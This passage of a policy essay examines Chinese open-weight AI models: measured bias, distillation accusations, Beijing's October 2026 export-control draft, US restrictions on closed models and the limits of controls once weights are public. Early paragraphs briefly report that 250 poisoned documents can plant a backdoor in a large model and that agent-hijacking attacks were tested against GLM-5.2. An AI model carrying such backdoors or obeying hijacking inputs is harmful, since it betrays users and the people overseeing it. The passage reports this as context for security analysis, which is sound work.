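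The measured bias looks more like compliance with censorship at home than an attempt to persuade foreigners. Companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public must pass content tests covering 31 listed risks (Sun, 2026, *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*). For a government in Latin America or the Middle East, the bias is small. But the tests used to measure it check for known talking points, so they could miss a subtler slant.

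Users can retrain a model to reduce bias they know about. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity did this with R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Hidden backdoors are harder to deal with because owners can't reliably remove what they can't find. Fedasiuk cites research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights. He gives no example of a Chinese developer planting a backdoor, and the same method would work on a model from any country.

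Ordinary security flaws seem to be shrinking. DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack in 2025, but when CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 in 2026, none worked. An automated system that tailored its attacks to the model did eventually succeed, but it needed more attempts than with other open-weight models and fewer than with American closed ones. Companies in China must by law assist state intelligence work, so spying through user data is a risk, but mostly with Chinese online services rather than downloaded models.

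### The distillation charge

American officials also complain that Chinese companies built their models partly by copying American ones through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

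Distillation is a standard technique. Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) notes that every AI lab uses it, and says that Washington should punish large-scale fraud rather than distillation itself. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection. If that is accurate, the fact that other labs also use distillation doesn't answer the charge.

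People disagree about how much distillation matters. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Fedasiuk is closer to the second view. DeepSeek R1's gain in efficiency came mainly from a change in training method, and Moonshot itself developed its system for coordinating swarms of agents. Ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

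The charge of copying has limited bearing on influence. Copying makes it cheaper to produce models to give away, and Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila, lists it as one reason for China's low training costs. But a Kenyan developer who builds on DeepSeek depends on it just as much whether or not DeepSeek copied anything.

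### Intent and effect

Chinese companies have their own reasons for open release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points to the attention DeepSeek attracted, which helps start-ups find investors and staff. Chips are scarce in China, so a company struggles to serve many users while training its next model. With open weights, users or hosting companies supply the chips to run the model. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, also see openness as a way to compensate for a shortage of computing power.

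The state still shapes these choices. In April 2026 the Chinese authorities ordered Meta and the AI company Manus to abandon Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, although Manus had moved to Singapore. The state also offers incentives. A development zone in Beijing refunds 40% of computing costs for companies that use Chinese chips and 30% for those that don't. Sun argues that incentives like these align companies with the government without orders. That makes it difficult, and perhaps pointless, to classify a release as "commercial" or "strategic".

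A company can increase its country's power while pursuing profit, so commercial motives don't refute the objection. Beijing's ambitions also don't prove that the policy works. Open release has given Chinese models a very large following among developers, but it has not yet produced much measurable dependence on them outside China. It also has not yet been shown to help China shape standards or win votes.

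Washington is in a poor position to object to the ambition of gaining influence through open models, because it shares that ambition. America's AI Action Plan calls for "leading open models founded on American values" and says open models could become global standards in parts of business and research, and therefore have "geostrategic value". China's plan argues that open source promotes innovation and avoids waste, and doesn't mention influence. Chinese state media are more explicit. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) quotes a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster that calls for an open-source ecosystem as part of "another order".

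Both governments want the world to build on their models, though the American government states its reasons more openly in its document. The lesson for other countries is to have more than one supplier. Ethiopia recovered some bargaining power in telecoms by splitting a contract between two Chinese companies, ZTE and Huawei.

### Fewer open models or more American ones?

The two objections to China's policy call for opposite responses. If open weights spread dangerous capabilities, everyone, including American companies, should release fewer powerful models, but if they spread influence, America should release more. Just Security takes the second view and warns that restricting American releases would push the world towards Chinese models.

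In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) tries to satisfy both objections with safer American open-weight models. The US government would promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose models met performance and safety standards, and pay only on delivery. Federal agencies that benefit from running their own models would favour secure American open ones. Closed-model companies would sell American open-weight developers the right to distil their models. The US government would share the resulting safety methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

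Hedlin starts from the claim that most capable open-weight models are Chinese, citing Lambert and Brand. Their paper supports a narrower claim, because it mainly measures adoption and compares performance only between the best open models from each region. It found China's best model ahead of America's from December 2024 to January 2026. The paper also predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. CAISI's judgement that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release is better evidence for the current position.

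The proposal addresses China's influence well. People use American open models when the models are good. The larger gpt-oss model, 180 days after release, had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its size class had at the same age. Poorer countries would also need affordable computing, which Hedlin's three measures don't provide.

It does less to limit proliferation, because a criminal can ignore the safer American model and download GLM-5.3. Misuse would fall only if Chinese developers adopted the American safety methods, or lost so many users that they stopped releasing models. Some of those methods don't exist yet. Filtering training data looks promising for biology, but there is no equivalent for hacking. The government would also need a test that could tell a lasting safeguard from one that users remove within a week. Selling distillation rights could worsen proliferation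 by moving the abilities of closed models into open ones sooner, leaving defenders less time to prepare.

A more cautious version would aim for an American model about as capable as the best Chinese open one, with stronger safeguards. Such a model would add little to what criminals can already download, and would give other governments a second supplier. To stay competitive, though, American developers would have to match every Chinese release, and Chinese companies would have the same reason to match every American one. These small increases in risk would add up.

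## What have Beijing and Washington done about the risk?

Chinese experts were discussing the dangers of open-weight models within two months of the Action Plan. In September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and AI, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a guide to AI risks and ways to reduce them. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The framework's drafters expected open models to make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", and thought flaws in a base model could spread to everything built on it. They also feared that terrorists could use AI systems, especially ones that look up documents while answering, to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

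The drafters therefore accepted much of the proliferation objection, but their remedies are weak. For open models they proposed only better assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. They also recommended keeping weapons-related data out of training, the method tested in *Deep Ignorance*. For extreme situations they suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control", which work only on machines the operator controls. The framework, which is not binding, grades risk by a system's intelligence, application and scale, but not by whether anyone can download it.

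### Talks about limiting access

In June and early July 2026, China's commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. Three people familiar with the talks described them to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The limits could have covered both open and closed models, but perhaps only future ones. Officials also discussed making theft of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

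FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, interprets the talks as a sign that Beijing was worried about what its own models could do. That is probably part of the reason, but two of Reuters' sources described a different fear, that Washington would use Anthropic's Mythos against China, and the measures on theft and funding are ways to protect a valuable industry. A government with those worries might restrict the sale of a model to one foreign company and still let everyone download it, which is roughly what Beijing later proposed.

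Some Chinese legal experts had gone further at a roundtable in May, proposing a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced ones. Under their proposal, developers could not publish the most sensitive frontier models, or could offer them only within China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a similar case for tiered release, with the degree of openness depending on a risk assessment and evidence that the model is safe.

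Later in July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* described a plan to add such controls to the next revision of China's technology export catalogue. It also described warnings to regulators from people in the industry. By then Xi had praised open source and called for controls on AI in the same speech. Webster concluded in August that the government wanted both and had not decided how to balance them. Webster notes that Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so officials must have considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. The same reasoning applies to GLM-5.3, which came out two weeks later.

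Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, because China already monitors its internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could more plausibly do so.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the export catalogue and took comments until 15 November. The announcement also ordered companies to register before they export any technology on the proposed list. That order took effect immediately and applies until a revised catalogue comes into force.

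Registration applies when a company sells ownership of a technology, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list, then reports the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. The announcement does not mention an approval step.

That makes the first reported registrations a little puzzling. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Neither company immediately confirmed this. If the announcement is right, officials treat open release as something companies register and perhaps need permission for.

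CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains that the catalogue has two parts: prohibited technologies, which companies may not export, and restricted ones, which they may export only under certain conditions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the previous revision, which added battery technologies eleven days before China released the Action Plan.

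The proposed bans include AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would be restricted. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that "non-state actors" could get hold of such technology and endanger China and everyone else, a reason familiar to Western proponents of the proliferation objection.

For large models, 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, reports three tests in the announcement's annex. Meeting any one of them makes a model's core technology restricted:

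- at least 10^26 operations of training compute
- at least 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights)
- a place in the global top ten for capability.

Companies also could not export a model trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and would need a licence to export a model of any size trained on the less sensitive "important data". Other entries cover AI agents, chip design and clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

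The catalogue would not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, which the ministry's spokesperson describes as mostly "report and export at once". Exports for cooperation among WAICO members would get "more convenience and support", though the spokesperson did not explain what that means.

荣 names three models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt because they are already public, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed and therefore not exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size threshold, but 荣 says it is in the top ten. It is also exempt because DeepSeek has published its weights.

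### A model just under the limits

Suppose a Chinese company trains a new model with 1.5 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Like most very large models, it uses only some of its parameters, in this case 50 billion, to process each token.

A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token, about two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. The total is therefore:

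6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10^24 operations

The model's training compute is 9% of the threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach the threshold, the company would have to train the same model on about 333 trillion tokens. The model is also 500 billion parameters below the size limit. However, the draft still restricts the model if it ranks sixth in the world.

The ranking test is therefore likely to largely determine whether the catalogue covers models built this way, and it's an odd test of danger. There are always ten models in the top ten, whether they are harmless or dangerous. Our hypothetical model would leave the top ten once five better ones appeared, even if its abilities hadn't changed. A company also can't know its model's rank for certain before others have tested it, and 荣's account does not name the ranking that officials would use. The test makes more sense as a way to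 identify valuable technology, and the spokesperson's promise to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue fits that purpose.

What the company can do with its restricted model depends on how it wants to supply it:

| Way of supplying the model | Treatment under the draft | Who gets the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Automatic licence; outside the catalogue once public | Anyone |
| Installation on a foreign customer's computers | Licence required | One customer |
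| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available | Only the company |
| API access | Not a technology export | Only the company |

A foreign bank that wants a private copy of an unpublished model would have to wait for a licence, even though the developer knows who the bank is and can put conditions in a contract. Publishing the same weights, which would let anyone download them, including criminals, would need little more than a filing. If the licence is delayed, the developer could presumably publish the model and let the bank download it.

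This is backwards if the aim is to prevent misuse. It makes more sense if Beijing mainly wants to stop foreigners from buying exclusive technology, as Meta tried to do with Manus, while keeping the commercial and diplomatic benefits of open release.

### How far does the draft meet the objections?

Beijing accepts in principle that proliferation should be prevented, but has done little about it in practice. The spokesperson speaks of preventing "loss of control and improper diffusion", but none of the three reported tests for large models measures a model's abilities in hacking or biology.

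The ban on malicious-code technology might matter more, because a prohibited technology can't get an automatic licence. The ministry's explanation doesn't make clear whether the ban covers general coding models. If it covers only systems built for attack, a successor to GLM-5.3 could write working exploits and still be released under an automatic licence. If it covers any model that can write exploits, it could stop Chinese companies from releasing their best models. The ban would do nothing about GLM-5.3 itself, whose weights are already public.

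Even an automatic licence gives officials some control, because a company has to file before it publishes, which gives them notice and a chance to object. A later revision could replace automatic approval with a real review for some models without creating a new system. The licence requirement is the closest Beijing has come to saying which technology point 5's term "non-sensitive" might exclude.

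The WAICO exception is the part most relevant to the strategic diffusion objection. If members get easier access to restricted technology, China is using AI exports to make membership of its organisation more attractive. That would be better evidence of a link between technology and diplomacy than download counts. But the advantage applies mostly to models that China has not made public, since anyone can download the public ones on the same terms.

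Countries that already run Chinese open-weight models lose nothing immediately, but the October draft leaves them less sure of getting the next one. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, published in July 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, predicted that openness and security would become harder to reconcile as Chinese models improved. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri, also at CNAS, describes the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights and considers the implications for countries that want control of their own AI.

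Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) emphasises the automatic licences for future open models. The draft's wording still allows open releases, but it would give Beijing a way to restrict them. A government that depends on Chinese models would be wise to keep copies of the weights and check that its applications can run on another developer's model.

### What Washington has restricted

The US government's most forceful action in 2026 applied to closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic could not verify users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic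 added safeguards, but in early July Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations.

Washington treated the use of a model on Anthropic's own servers as an export, whereas Beijing's draft restricts the transfer of the model itself and expressly exempts API access. Beijing's approach disrupts customers less. Washington's approach is better for preventing misuse because it controls access to the model's abilities rather than to the file. That advantage lasts only while nobody can download an equivalent model.

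After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July, Americans argued about whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, or all open-weight models. More than 200 companies and organisations opposed broad limits in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July and posted in August. The signatories accept that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that closed models can also fail or leak, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

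Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power. But Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, also signed. Anthropic did not. The letter's case for defenders is sound but limited. It doesn't specify how capable a model must be before its developer should keep the weights private, and it doesn't mention China. Someone could accept its argument and still favour restricting a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons.

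Khawam had already outlined escalating sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models. Others had proposed putting Chinese companies on the Entity List, an American register of foreign organisations that suppliers need a licence to sell to. Sun thinks, in Lawfare, that such measures would backfire, because a company cut off from American suppliers depends more on the Chinese state and has more reason to follow its priorities.

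A ban on open-weight models was still hypothetical in November. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what such a ban would look like, whether a government could implement it, and what it would mean for countries that want digital sovereignty.

### Can controls work once the weights are public?

Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but would not remove copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. Khawam argues that controls can still work at chokepoints where a government can make someone comply.

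The companies that host a very large model are one such place. Most users of Kimi K3 have to rent access, and the US government could forbid American cloud companies to offer it. It could also ban the model from government systems or order American sites to remove the download. Law-abiding companies would obey, and Moonshot would lose users and some influence.

A criminal group would not obey a ban on using Chinese models, and the use of smaller models is even harder to stop because they run on ordinary hardware. A ban would therefore do more to limit influence than to prevent misuse, and it would take a cheap defensive tool away from the organisations that complied.

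Supporters of controls don't need them to be perfect, though. Just Security, which opposes relying on them, acknowledges that they may gain time and make a rival's progress harder. A control that delayed the next capable open model by three months could prevent real harm even if it stopped working after that.

Governments can best control a model before its release, when one company has the only copies. Washington can do this for American models, but only Beijing can do it for Chinese ones. Washington can influence Chinese releases mainly by persuading or pressuring the Chinese government.

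In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report. They had also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Caixin reported the dialogue as part of a deal that included reciprocal tariff cuts and more flights, so the dialogue may depend on trade relations between the two countries.

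An incident channel is useful after something has gone wrong. To limit a dangerous open release, the governments would have to agree beforehand on what counts as dangerous and how to test for it, and each would need some confidence that the other was restraining its own companies. CNAS points out that without reliable tests, officials will misjudge some models, and a model wrongly cleared for open release spreads worldwide. Japan's testers first gave GLM-5.3 a misleadingly low score, which shows how such a mistake could happen.
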